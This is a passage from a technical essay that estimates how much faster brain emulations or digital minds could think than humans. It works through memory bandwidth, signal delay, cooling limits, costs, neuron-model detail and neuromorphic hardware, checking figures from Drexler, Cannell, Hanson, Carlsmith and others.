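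If every millisecond of brain time included one memory fetch that couldn't start until the previous one finished, reads from the L2 cache would limit the speed-up to between 4,000 and 7,000, and reads from the L1 cache to 47,000. Main memory is on separate chips and takes longer still. A faster clock would not help unless the memory also got faster.

Fetching many values at once avoids some of these waits, but it requires more bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Lloyd gives the extreme case of a computer that reads 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 bits a second. He says one full pass would take about 10,000 years, though dividing the first figure by the second gives about 3,000.

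The effect of bandwidth on a brain copy depends on how the designers arrange memory and arithmetic. A serial machine has one processor, which handles synaptic events one at a time. At three billion events a second, it would take more than nine hours to simulate one second of thought.

A graphics chip has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel and share a main memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion bytes of main memory and can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. At one byte per synapse, a copy of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill 1,250 of these chips. Simulating one second of brain time requires reading at least 100 trillion bytes, one for each synaptic event, and together the chips can read about 4,000 trillion bytes a second. The speed-up would therefore be at most about 40, however fast the arithmetic units were. A speed-up of 10,000 would take at least 300,000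 chips, each using less than 1% of its memory.

In-memory designs go further and do the arithmetic where the data is stored, as a synapse does. In reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed an extreme version with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network. Nothing would have to be fetched, and each layer could finish in a few ticks. The engineer estimated that a language model with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

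Distance then becomes a problem again. Erdil calculated that 10^15 multipliers on a single piece of silicon would cover about two square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that designers would use some 10,000 separate chips with optical links and keep each chip's clock fast. That would keep every multiplier busy, but Erdil pointed out that it would not shorten the trip for a signal that had to visit many chips in turn.

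The brain's 10^14 synapses would need a tenth of that silicon, about 180 million H100s' worth. Laid flat, it would be 420 metres wide, and the time light takes to cross it would limit the speed-up to about 7,000 if signals had to keep the relative timing of ordinary nerve fibres. Stacked with one litre for each chip, it would fill a cubic building 56 metres wide, raising the limit to about 54,000. Most connections in a brain are short, so a good layout would slow only the long ones. A speed-up of a million would still require much denser hardware than present chips, or multipliers that many synapses share.

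### Testing the 10,000-fold claim

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure comes from a short calculation:

1,000,000,000 switchings per second / (1,000 switchings per spike × 100 spikes per second) = 10,000

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement imagines hundreds of transistors that hold the strength of one spike and change state a thousand times in a row as the spike travels and interacts with its surroundings. It does not claim that a thousand transistors can imitate a neuron. It calls the thousand switchings a generous allowance, but they cover only the signal a spike carries, not the work of deciding whether to fire. According to the supplement, there is no known consensus on how much work that decision takes, but it would be surprising if it took well over a thousand switchings in series, since biology tends to compute in parallel.

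A thousand transistor operations in sequence is a reasonable allowance for a simple model of a neuron, provided the designers have unlimited parallel hardware. Critics object that a thousand is far too few, and they are right about the total work, since an 8-bit multiplier alone has about 2,000 transistors and an average cortical neuron has 17,500 synapses. But the speed of a single mind depends on how many operations have to follow one another. A machine can multiply every input at once, then add the products in pairs, add those sums in pairs, and so on, so fifteen rounds of addition are enough for 17,500 numbers. At about ten gates in a row for each round, the additions take 150 gates, and the multiplication, the leak and the comparison with the threshold might bring the total to 250.

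The figure of 100 spikes a second is less suitable than it looks, because the average neuron fires less than once a second. The speed of a chain of thought depends on the time from one neuron's spike to the next neuron's response, which is usually 10 milliseconds or more. Since 10 milliseconds is also the gap between spikes at 100 a second, the calculation still holds.

The argument is weakest where it relies on clock speed. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that transistors switch a billion times a second, which is modest, since a gate with short wires can respond in perhaps 10 picoseconds. But they also write that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster than human ones using only hardware that existed in 2025, and Erdil's figures suggest a much smaller advantage for the computers people were building from those transistors. AI chips combine a layer's inputs with its connection strengths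 by multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). An A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, over 6,000 clock cycles, to multiply any two matrices. To use most of the chip's arithmetic units, the matrices have to be so large that one multiplication takes about 100 microseconds.

The table shows how quickly each kind of hardware could compute one 10-millisecond step of brain activity, assuming the step needs either a thousand operations in a row or a single matrix multiplication. The times exclude signal travel between chips.

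| How the machine does one step | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gates in a row, custom circuit | 10 nanoseconds | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 ticks of a one-billion-tick clock | 1 microsecond | 10,000 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 | 4.5 microseconds | 2,200 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication on an A100 | 100 microseconds | 100 |

So 10,000 is a fair estimate for machines that engineers could build from present transistors at great expense, but it is five to a hundred times too high for an A100. The engineer who proposed the separate multipliers thought nobody would build them soon, because slower systems that share hardware earn more from the same silicon and power.

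The engineer also offered a test based on human reaction time. A person responds to an event in about 300 milliseconds. By the engineer's estimate, 187 of these are left for thinking after the time taken by the nerves to the eyes and limbs, which allows 187 steps in a row at one step a millisecond. With ten ticks for each step and almost no delay in the wiring, a million-fold speed-up would need a clock of 6.25 billion ticks a second. The H100's clock, at 1.755 billion, would give a speed-up of about 280,000. If each step takes the brain 10 milliseconds, only about 19 steps fit, and the same clock would give a speed-up of 2.8 million. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because fifteen rounds of addition fit into ten ticks only if each tick can cover more than one round.

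### How fast language models write

Large language models are the most capable machines whose serial speed people can measure directly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't start one until all the earlier ones are finished. Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers, each needing two matrix multiplications in a row. At 100 microseconds each, these multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens a second per user. The chip can serve many users at once, but this doesn't speed up any single answer.

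This estimate dates from when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, and it describes the speed at which a chip is used efficiently. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same model could generate about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the arithmetic units would be idle. Hardware that keeps the model's values close to the arithmetic units has run faster. Cerebras, which makes a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer, reported in 2025 that its machines ran large open models at more than 2,000 tokens a second for one user.

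A person typing quickly writes about one word a second, according to a comparison in the discussion of Erdil's post. The fastest systems of 2025 wrote about 2,000 tokens a second, or roughly 1,500 words, which is more than a thousand times faster. But typing speed depends on how fast fingers move, and much human thought never becomes words. Models that reason step by step also write a lot of intermediate text before answering. At 2,000 tokens a second, writing 20,000 tokens of it takes ten seconds, which may be longer than a person needs for the same question. A model with fewer layers writes faster but usually less well, so speeds are hard to compare without a measure of quality.

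A computer can play chess as well as a person but more slowly. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on ordinary computers could also match the best players, but only when given far more time than a person had.

Erdil compares total arithmetic, estimating that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second and that a language model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations to produce a token. The brain would therefore have enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and he concludes that present models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This comparison does not account for steps that must be done in sequence. If neurons had to carry out 200 multiplications one after another, at 10 milliseconds each, every token would take two seconds. The brain could work on thousands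 of texts at once, but it would extend each at only a hundredth of the speed Erdil gives for graphics chips.

A person speaks two or three words a second, which leaves time for perhaps 30 or 40 consecutive neural steps per word. In Erdil's model, a language model performs 200 consecutive matrix multiplications per token, each much faster than a neural step. Because the brain works differently, a language model's writing speed is only a loose guide to how quickly the same hardware could run a human mind.

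## Power and cooling for a brain run faster

Signal delays and memory limit how fast a single thought can advance, while heat limits how many circuits can work at that speed in one place. Drexler described a water-cooled block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that would run a million times faster than a brain, and he expected cooling to be the only thing that might slow it down.

### Checking the mug

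Fifteen watts times a million is 15 megawatts, about as much as 21,000 H100 chips draw at full power. Three tons of water a minute is 50 kilograms a second. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,186 joules, so the water would warm by 72 °C. If it enters at 15 °C it leaves at 87 °C, just short of boiling. (With American short tons the rise is 79 °C.)

These sums cover the water but not the heat's route into it. A channel's wall has to be hotter than the water, or no heat would flow. For smooth flow in a round channel the gap is

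gap = q × d / (4.36 × k)

where q is the heat passing through each unit of wall area, d is the channel's width and k is the thermal conductivity of water. Freitas gives k as 0.56 watts per metre per degree at 0 °C and 0.68 at 100 °C. A mug 8 centimetres across and 10 tall has a volume of about 500 cubic centimetres, so each cubic centimetre would give off 30 kilowatts. Suppose channels 40 micrometres wide fill half of the block. They have 25 square metres of wall between them, which spreads the heat out to 60 watts per square centimetre, and the gap is about 8 °C. The hottest circuits would then be at about 95 °C, which chips can survive.

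Pumping the water is harder. If the 40-micrometre channels ran the whole length of the mug, the water would have to move at 20 metres per second, which would take a pressure of about 200 atmospheres and a megawatt of pumping power, 7% of the heat removed. Channels one centimetre long, fed by wider pipes, would need a hundredth of the pressure, because the water would be split among ten times as many channels and so travel a tenth as far at a tenth of the speed. Halving the width of the channels would cut the temperature gap to a quarter but quadruple the pressure. *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (2025) reports experiments that found the same kind of trade-off.

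The wider pipes also take up room. If the supply and return pipes each filled a quarter of the mug's cross-section, water would enter at 40 metres per second, fast enough to wear away most materials. The narrow channels would get perhaps another quarter of the block and would have to shrink to about 28 micrometres to keep the same gap. The system would then need roughly 16 atmospheres of pressure and 80 kilowatts of pumping power, or 0.5% of the heat. HRL (2026), a research laboratory that sells cooling blocks for AI chips, claims about the same ratio for its product, under 5 watts of pumping for each kilowatt removed.

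That leaves a quarter of the mug for circuits. If 100 trillion synapses were spread along the channel walls, each would have a patch about 0.4 micrometres square. At the density of an H100, that is enough for about 18 transistors, but an 8-bit multiplier needs about 2,000. The mug therefore needs either parts much smaller than today's or many layers of circuits on each wall, and every extra layer puts more material between the heat and the water.

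Boiling the water would reduce the flow needed to under 6 kilograms a second, because turning a kilogram of water into steam absorbs over seven times as much heat as warming it by 72 °C. But at atmospheric pressure, that much steam would have to leave through a mug-sized pipe at about 1,900 metres per second, several times the speed of sound in steam. Only partial boiling, or boiling at much higher pressure, could help a machine this compact.

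### Hotter than the Sun?

*Brain Efficiency* arrives at almost the same power as Drexler, 10 megawatts for a millionfold speed-up, and draws a much gloomier conclusion. Cannell puts the temperature of such a machine "well above the surface of the sun". He gets this from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which a surface radiates away all the heat it receives:

T = (M/σ)^(1/4)

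Here M is the power per square metre and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. He spreads the power over 0.01 square metres. An ordinary brain, which he takes to use 10 watts, would then have an M of 1,000 watts per square metre and a T of 364 kelvin, or 91 °C, which he describes as hot enough to boil the blood. At 10 megawatts, T is about 11,500 kelvin, twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

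The radiating area is too small because it covers only one face of a cube 10 centimetres wide, or 0.01 square metres. A ball with the volume of a human brain has a surface of 0.058 square metres. With that area, a 20-watt brain in empty space would settle at about 7 °C, but the sped-up machine would still reach some 7,400 kelvin.

The larger problem is that hardly any computing hardware cools itself by radiation. Cannell gives the power density of a 2021 graphics processor as close to a million watts per square metre. The same formula puts its temperature at nearly 1,800 °C, yet such chips run below 100 °C because air or water carries the heat away. Blood cools the brain in the same way. About three-quarters of a litre flows through it each minute, and needs to warm by less than half a degree to remove 20 watts.

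When critics objected, Cannell said the formula was only meant to show how hot a machine would get without active cooling, as it would in a vacuum. He is right about that case. A surface at 100 °C radiates only 0.11 watts per square centimetre, so a 10-megawatt mind in space would need a radiator of about 9,000 square metres, larger than a football pitch. But a machine on Earth could be cooled with water, so the argument doesn't count against it.

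### How cooling changes with size

Cannell also argued that shrinking a brain without reducing its power would make it hotter. A brain ten times narrower would have a hundredth of the surface area, and by the radiation formula its temperature would be 3.2 times higher. One critic replied that heat leaves a real machine by conduction, at a rate per unit area proportional to the temperature difference divided by the distance. Shrinking the machine tenfold shortens that distance tenfold. If the wires use most of the power, shorter wires also cut the power tenfold, and the temperature does not change.

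Cannell answered that the synapses would use as much energy as before. If synapses and wires each used half of the original power, the smaller machine would need 55% of that power, and by the critic's formula the temperature difference between it and its coolant would be 5.5 times as large. The brain is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than the blood that cools it, so the difference would grow to at most about 14 °C. Evolution could not easily provide blood that cold, but an engineer can use colder water.

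The conduction model has its own limit. In a solid ball with circuits spread evenly through it, the centre is hotter than the surface by

ΔT = P / (8πkR)

where P is the total power, R is the radius and k is the material's conductivity, about 150 watts per metre per degree for silicon. The power a solid ball can lose therefore grows only in proportion to its radius. With channels running through the machine, the limit is the amount of water that can get in and out. That is the water's speed times the cross-section of the pipes, which grows with the square of the radius.

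The table applies each model to a brain-sized machine that uses 20 watts at normal speed. The last row assumes that water flows as fast as in Drexler's mug.

| How the heat leaves | How the maximum power grows with radius | Maximum power | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from a surface at 100 °C | R² | 63 W | 3 |
| Conduction through solid silicon, with the centre 60 °C above the surface | R | 15 kW | 770 |
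| Water pumped through internal channels | R² | 28 MW | 1.4 million |

So the disagreement is over whether the machine has pipes to carry cooling water through it. Even with pipes, Cannell is right that large three-dimensional machines are hard to cool. Doubling the width lets four times as much water through but makes room for eight times as many circuits, so each circuit has to run at half the speed. The maximum speed-up is inversely proportional to width, as it is when signal delay is the limit.

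### What coolers have achieved

Engineers can etch water channels into the chip itself, close to the transistors. *Microsoft Unveils Microfluidic Cooling Breakthrough to Tame Overheating AI Chips* (Ticong, 2025) reports Microsoft's claim that such channels remove heat up to three times better than cold plates, the water-cooled metal blocks that data centres press against their chips. A less drastic design sprays water onto an AI chip's package and handles about 300 watts of heat per square centimetre (*In Package Direct on Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid Compatible Manifold*, Electronics Cooling, 2025).

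Test devices have gone much further. Song Bai's group at Peking University built a cooler with three layers: one distributes the water, one turns it into tiny jets, and one is a set of channels with zigzag walls (*A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design*, 2026). It removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre, nearly half of what the same area of the Sun's surface radiates. The university's announcement, *Next-Gen Cooling* (Babar, 2025), gives the pumping power as 0.9 watts per square centimetre and the ratio of heat to pumping power as 13,000. These two figures come from different tests, since 3,000 divided by 0.9 is about 3,300. Electronics For You's *Three layer microfluidic device cools small electronics* reports the ratio of 13,000 for a test at 1,000 watts per square centimetre.

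*Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* (2026), a South Korean paper, has the most useful result for Drexler's mug. It reports removing over 2,000 watts per square centimetre with room-temperature water while keeping the chip below 100 °C. The pressure drop was 7.8 kilopascals, less than a tenth of an atmosphere. At 1,180 watts per square centimetre, pumping took one watt for every 106,000 watts of heat removed. The device was 0.88 millimetres thick, so its highest load was about 23 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, three-quarters of the mug's power density. But it was a single layer with a heater in place of working circuits, and that volume excludes the supply pipes.

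Stacks of chips, which a compact brain-like machine would need, are further behind. In *Heat-removal performance scaling of interlayer cooled chip stacks* (2010), researchers ran water between three layers of silicon and removed 390 watts, or 3.9 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, with a temperature rise of 55 °C. They noted that only cooling between the layers gains capacity as layers are added. An IBM scaling study, *Benchmarking study on the thermal management landscape for 3D ICs*, calculated that a stack of 50 chips could reach 29 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, almost exactly the mug's figure. That stack would measure only 2 by 4 by 2.55 millimetres, and about 25,000 such stacks would fit in the mug if no space were left for pipes. *Through-chip microchannels for three-dimensional integrated circuits cooling* (2023) proposes vertical channels through the whole stack, and gives a maximum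 of 15 kilowatts per square centimetre of chip area for a rise of 60 °C.

Nobody has a working processor at these densities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says in *Minitherms3D* that present chip stacks are limited to layers of low-power logic, partly because heat cannot get out of them. The programme of that name aims to more than double the heat removed per unit of volume. Its contractors have to handle an average of more than 150 watts per square centimetre in each layer, with hot spots above 1,000, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Teledyne, HRL move forward on scalable thermal management*.

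Drexler may have become less optimistic about cooling. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a 1997 slide comparing cooling methods, lists his design for branching pipes at 10 kilowatts per square centimetre of outer surface, while the mug would have to give off 43. At the slide's figure, a mug with the same circuits could run about 235,000 times faster than a brain, a fairly small reduction for an estimate made in 1986.

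### Power at three speeds

These comparisons assume that the machine uses as much energy per event as neurons do. The next table shows how much the results change without that assumption, using 10^14 synaptic events per second of brain time and the minimum energies already worked out for each kind of hardware.

| What the machine is assumed to use | Speed-up 1 | Speed-up 1,000 | Speed-up 1,000,000 |
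|---|---|---|---|
| As much energy per event as a living brain, 20 W in total | 20 W | 20 kW | 20 MW |
| Cannell's floor for conventional hardware: noisy analog synapses, and wires that lose all of their signal energy | 0.2–2 W | 0.2–2 kW | 0.2–2 MW |
| One bit erased per event at the Landauer limit, and nothing else | 0.3 microwatts | 0.3 milliwatts | 0.3 W |
| Reversible circuits that start from Cannell's floor, take 1,000 steps per millisecond of brain time, respond in a picosecond, and lose nothing to leakage or the power supply | 0.8–8 microwatts | 0.8–8 W | 0.2–2 MW, no saving |

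At a speed-up of 1,000, cooling is manageable in every row. Even with neuron-like energy use, 20 kilowatts spread over the surface of a brain-sized machine is 35 watts per square centimetre, less than many processors give off today. A solid block of silicon would overheat slightly in the middle, so the machine would need a few internal cooling channels.

At a millionfold speed-up, the assumption matters a great deal. Neuron-like hardware the size of a brain would give off about 15 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, four times what the 2010 stack managed. At the top of Cannell's range, the figure would be 1.5 kilowatts, well within what the 2010 cooling could handle. That stack was only a centimetre across, though, and a brain-sized machine would have to feed some 13,000 of them through shared pipes. If Cannell's floor is correct and somebody could build hardware that reached it, a millionfold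 speed-up would, by Cannell's numbers, look easier to cool than Drexler's mug. The machine in the third row would need no special cooling, but nobody knows how to build it.

### What speed costs

Even when engineers can remove the heat, doing so costs money. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed up to about a million times human speed. A brain uses a huge number of slow parts, so a faster copy can run the same number of parts at a higher rate, or share fewer fast parts among many neurons. Doubling the speed then doubles both the cost per hour and the amount of thought produced per hour.

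Apart from the cost of the hardware, an hour of thinking therefore costs the same at any speed in that range. With neuron-like energy use and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the mug would use $1,500 of electricity an hour. It would do an engineer's working year in ten seconds, using 42 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about four dollars, the same as if the work were spread over a year.

Present hardware costs far more than its electricity. Storing a brain's synaptic strengths takes 1,250 H100s, which could reach a speed-up of about 40 at best. At an assumed $30,000 each, paid off over five years, the chips cost about $860 an hour, while their electricity costs about $90 an hour, so owners have good reason to run them as fast as possible.

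Reversible hardware changes this, because its energy use per operation rises with speed. If H is the hourly cost of the hardware, s is the speed-up and E is what energy and cooling for an hour of thought would cost at a speed-up of one, then

cost of an hour of thought = H/s + E × s

Running hardware faster reduces the rent for a given amount of computation but increases the energy bill. The cheapest speed is √(H/E), where the two costs are equal, so Hanson expects emulations on reversible hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling. If hardware became four times cheaper, the cheapest speed would fall by half, because it would pay to use more machines and run them more slowly. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than the typical worker, because having one mind coordinate many tasks is worth the extra cost.

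He imagines these minds packed into dense, hot cities, where branching cooling pipes fill about half of the volume. The pipes would bring in a slurry of ice and water and take away water close to boiling, so the hardware would have to work at that temperature. Each kilogram of ice absorbs 334 kilojoules as it melts, so a slurry that is half ice could cool Drexler's mug with about 27 kilograms a second instead of 50. The square law applies to cities too. A city ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the area through which pipes can enter, so at the same water speed its hardware has to run at a tenth of the power density.

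How soon this becomes affordable depends on how much more efficient chips can get. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from the institute Forethought, estimate this in arithmetic operations per joule. They put current chips at about 10^13, and cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that the current approach to chipmaking could make chips about 200 times more efficient. For the ultimate limit of irreversible computing, they divide 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by ten erasures per operation to get 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times their figure for current chips. They add that reversible computing could exceed this limit, and they describe the whole note as rough.

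Ten erasures is an optimistic assumption. That covers little more than the loss of one of the two 8-bit inputs, but an ordinary 8-bit multiplier discards about 140 bits during the calculation. Using 140 would reduce the remaining gain to about 200,000, unless the multiplier undid its intermediate steps reversibly.

The 200-fold improvement would bring chips to about 0.5 femtojoules per operation. Cannell calculates a minimum of 3.2 femtojoules for a digital multiplication and 1.6 for an analog one. These minimums are three to six times higher, but operations vary in precision, so the two estimates don't really conflict. Both imply that conventional chips can become roughly two orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, and that further progress would require a different kind of hardware.

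At 10^13 operations per joule and one operation per synaptic event, the arithmetic for a brain's 10^14 events a second already takes only 10 watts. Fetching the synaptic strengths takes much more power. Cannell estimates that moving 10^15 bits about 3 centimetres from a graphics chip's memory uses 3 kilojoules. The brain's events require about that many bits each second, so fetching them would take 3 kilowatts at normal speed and 3 gigawatts at a million times that speed. Putting the memory beside the arithmetic would therefore save about as much energy as all the improvement Epoch expects from conventional chips.

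## Artificial neurons: what they must reproduce and how fast they run today

Under Drexler's plan, engineers would copy every neuron and connect the copies in the same way. If the copies are accurate enough, the machine should think as the brain does, even if nobody understands how. But engineers would still need a good theory of neurons to decide which properties of the cell to copy.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) found that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes simulated worms that reproduce specific behaviours. The map shows which cells connect, but little about how strongly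 each connection acts or how each cell responds.

A simplified copy is also hard to check, because in most of the brain nobody knows what task a circuit performs or can tell whether the copy still performs it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

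### What a copy might have to include

A copy needs at least spikes and synapses. In the simplest model, a spike reaching a synapse adds a fixed amount, the synapse's strength, to the receiving neuron's voltage. Computing this takes one addition. Estimates of how finely the brain sets these strengths run from less than one bit to about five bits per synapse, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Real synapses also fail at random. A machine can imitate these failures with random numbers and little computation, unless the brain controls them in some complicated way, which one neuroscientist he consulted considered an open question.

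The copy probably does not have to reproduce every spike exactly. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike out of millions in a simulated brain network, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. Real brains keep working even though random disturbances constantly shift their spikes, so most of their functions can't depend on exact patterns. Some circuits are exceptions, such as those that barn owls use to locate sounds, where timing matters to less than a millisecond.

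Dendrites are harder to simplify. Many models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, but real dendrites do more than add up nearby inputs, and they can fire their own spikes. In one study of living animals, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, argued that this adds little computation, because a dendrite is a branching tree and each branch receives only its own inputs. A point neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function might take 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, brings the total to 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total would be only about 11 times that of the point neuron.

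The argument is strongest for a machine that already recalculates every input at every step. A machine that saves computation by updating only when spikes arrive would lose much of that saving if it had to update hundreds of branches every millisecond.

The main evidence on the other side comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of one large cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 20 million operations to predict each millisecond of the neuron's activity. When they removed one type of receptor from the detailed model, a single hidden layer was enough. The version published in 2021 gave a depth of five to eight layers. Simulating 100 billion neurons in real time with the seven-layer network would take 2 × 10^21 operations a second.

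Carlsmith doubts that the brain needs that much computation. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough, and they required very precise predictions of both voltage and spikes. Besides, a system that takes a large computer to predict, such as a hurricane, isn't necessarily a large computer itself.

Neurons also communicate in ways other than the usual kind of synapse. Some exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions. Others release peptides or gases such as nitric oxide, which spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. They maintain the brain and may also take part in its computations.

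A copy might fail without these details, but including them should not slow it much, because drifting chemicals and glia mostly act over tenths of a second or longer. Updating each of 85 billion glial cells ten times a second, at 100 operations an update, would take 8.5 × 10^13 operations a second, less than a tenth of what the neurons need in the simplest models. The difficulty is knowing what to compute. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, present models mostly omit the chemicals that adjust groups of neurons, and nobody knows which of these details a faithful copy requires.

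The copy must also learn, and learning changes both how readily neurons fire and how their synapses respond. A learning rule that acts only when spikes arrive adds a few operations to each synaptic event. If every synapse needs an update every millisecond, 10^14 synapses require at least 10^17 operations a second, a hundred to a thousand times more than the simplest models do.

Biology seems to tolerate a lot of imprecision. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produce rhythms that drive the muscles. Astrid Prinz, Eve Marder and a colleague simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified form of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could give nearly the same rhythm. But Marder told Open Philanthropy that the real circuit also moves smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do.

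### Estimates of the computing needed

Carlsmith measures computing in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 per second would plausibly match what the brain does. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 per second is needed.

He gets the range by multiplying two uncertain numbers, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reaching synapses each second and 1 to 100 operations for each. The upper figure of 100 allows for computing how each synaptic current rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated at 40 operations. With the narrower estimate of about 10^14 synaptic events a second, the range shrinks to roughly 10^14 to 10^16.

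Computing when each neuron fires adds to this. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a spike less than once a second. For simple neurons, updating the neurons and processing the spikes at synapses therefore take about the same amount of work.

Drexler reached a similar figure in 2019 by a different method, comparing the computing used by several deep learning systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity.

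Sandberg and Bostrom gave much higher figures in 2008 because they asked what it would take to copy a brain at a chosen level of detail, not merely match its abilities. Their estimates run from 10^15 operations a second for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at their workshop expected a copy to need between 10^18 and 10^25.

The table shows how these levels of detail affect speed. The speeds are for a 100-megawatt data centre that does 10^13 operations per joule, the figure Davidson and colleagues give for current chips. They assume that arithmetic is the only limit, although in practice fetching data would slow the data centre far more than arithmetic does.

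| What the machine calculates | Operations per second of brain time | Speed-up at 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| One addition for each spike reaching a synapse | 10^13–10^15 | 1 million–100 million |
| A simple point neuron, updated every millisecond | about 10^15 | 1 million |
| Ion channels in each neuron, without dendrites | 1.2 × 10^17 | 8,000 |
| Every synapse, updated every millisecond | 10^17–10^18 | 1,000–10,000 |
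| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 0.5 |
| The chemistry inside every cell | 10^25 | 0.0001 |

Simulating a neuron's ion channels takes about 120 times as much computation as treating it as a single point. Simulating its chemistry would make the machine run 10,000 times slower than living neurons.

Extra detail in the neuron model slows a simulation much less if the designers can use unlimited parallel hardware. Each layer of the seven-layer network might take 200 gates in a row, or 1,400 for all seven. At 10 picoseconds a gate, that is 14 nanoseconds for each millisecond of brain time, a speed-up of about 70,000. So if a mind needs the most demanding neuron model in the table, short of simulating the neuron's chemistry, a data centre of graphics chips could not run it fast, but hardware with enough circuits and a way to cool them could.

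Hanson makes a similar allowance in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits known when he wrote switched in 1.5 picoseconds. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in the time these circuits take to switch 10,000 times, a copy of a brain would run more than a million times faster than the original. With ordinary 10-picosecond gates, the same program would run 200,000 times faster than the brain.

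### How an electronic neuron works

An analog electronic neuron does not calculate any of these steps. It is a circuit that obeys the same equation as the cell's membrane:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_rest) + I

C is the capacitance, V the voltage, g the conductance of the leak, V_rest the voltage the neuron settles at without input, and I the current from its synapses. A neuron's membrane acts as the capacitor. A chip uses a pair of conductors separated by an insulator, and transistors provide the leak.

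When V reaches a threshold, a second circuit resets it and sends out a digital message with the neuron's address. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* describes how BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, receives these messages. Each synapse circuit holds a label and sends a pulse of current to its neuron if the label matches the incoming address. A stored 6-bit number (64 possible values) sets the size of the pulse, which can raise or lower the voltage.

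An artificial neuron's speed depends on its time constant, C/g, which is its capacitance divided by its leak conductance. A cortical neuron's time constant is 10 to 20 milliseconds. A chip circuit with a capacitance of two picofarads and a leak resistance of five million ohms has a time constant of 10 microseconds, so it naturally runs about a thousand times faster. Slowing it to the living neuron's pace would take a leak resistance of at least five billion ohms, which is hard to build accurately in a small space. According to *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019), the Heidelberg designers simply used the capacitances and conductances that the chip technology provides.

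Accuracy was another reason. At very small currents, tiny differences between transistors make supposedly identical neurons behave differently. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS engineers chose larger currents to make their circuits more accurate, which also sped them up by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

BrainScaleS neurons can also follow a slightly more complex equation, in which the voltage rises sharply near the threshold and a slow current makes the cell less excitable after it fires. Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner, who proposed this model in 2005, found that it predicted 96% of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Models of this kind do less well on real cells, predicting 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of the cortex's main type of neuron. Even those tests injected current directly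 into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

The chip can imitate some of what dendrites do. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) explains how users can connect several neuron circuits into one larger neuron with separate compartments. Each circuit adds 256 synapses to the neuron, but using more circuits per neuron leaves fewer neurons on the chip.

The chip also learns. Every synapse has a sensor that records how closely in time spikes on its two sides follow one another, and two small processors read the sensors and adjust the stored strengths. The processors can run any rule a programmer writes. According to *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024), they can also change the neurons' settings and the connections between them, which lets the chip imitate the growth and loss of synapses. Drexler wanted a nanocomputer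 beside every synapse, but each processor on this chip serves 65,536 synapses.

### Machines built so far

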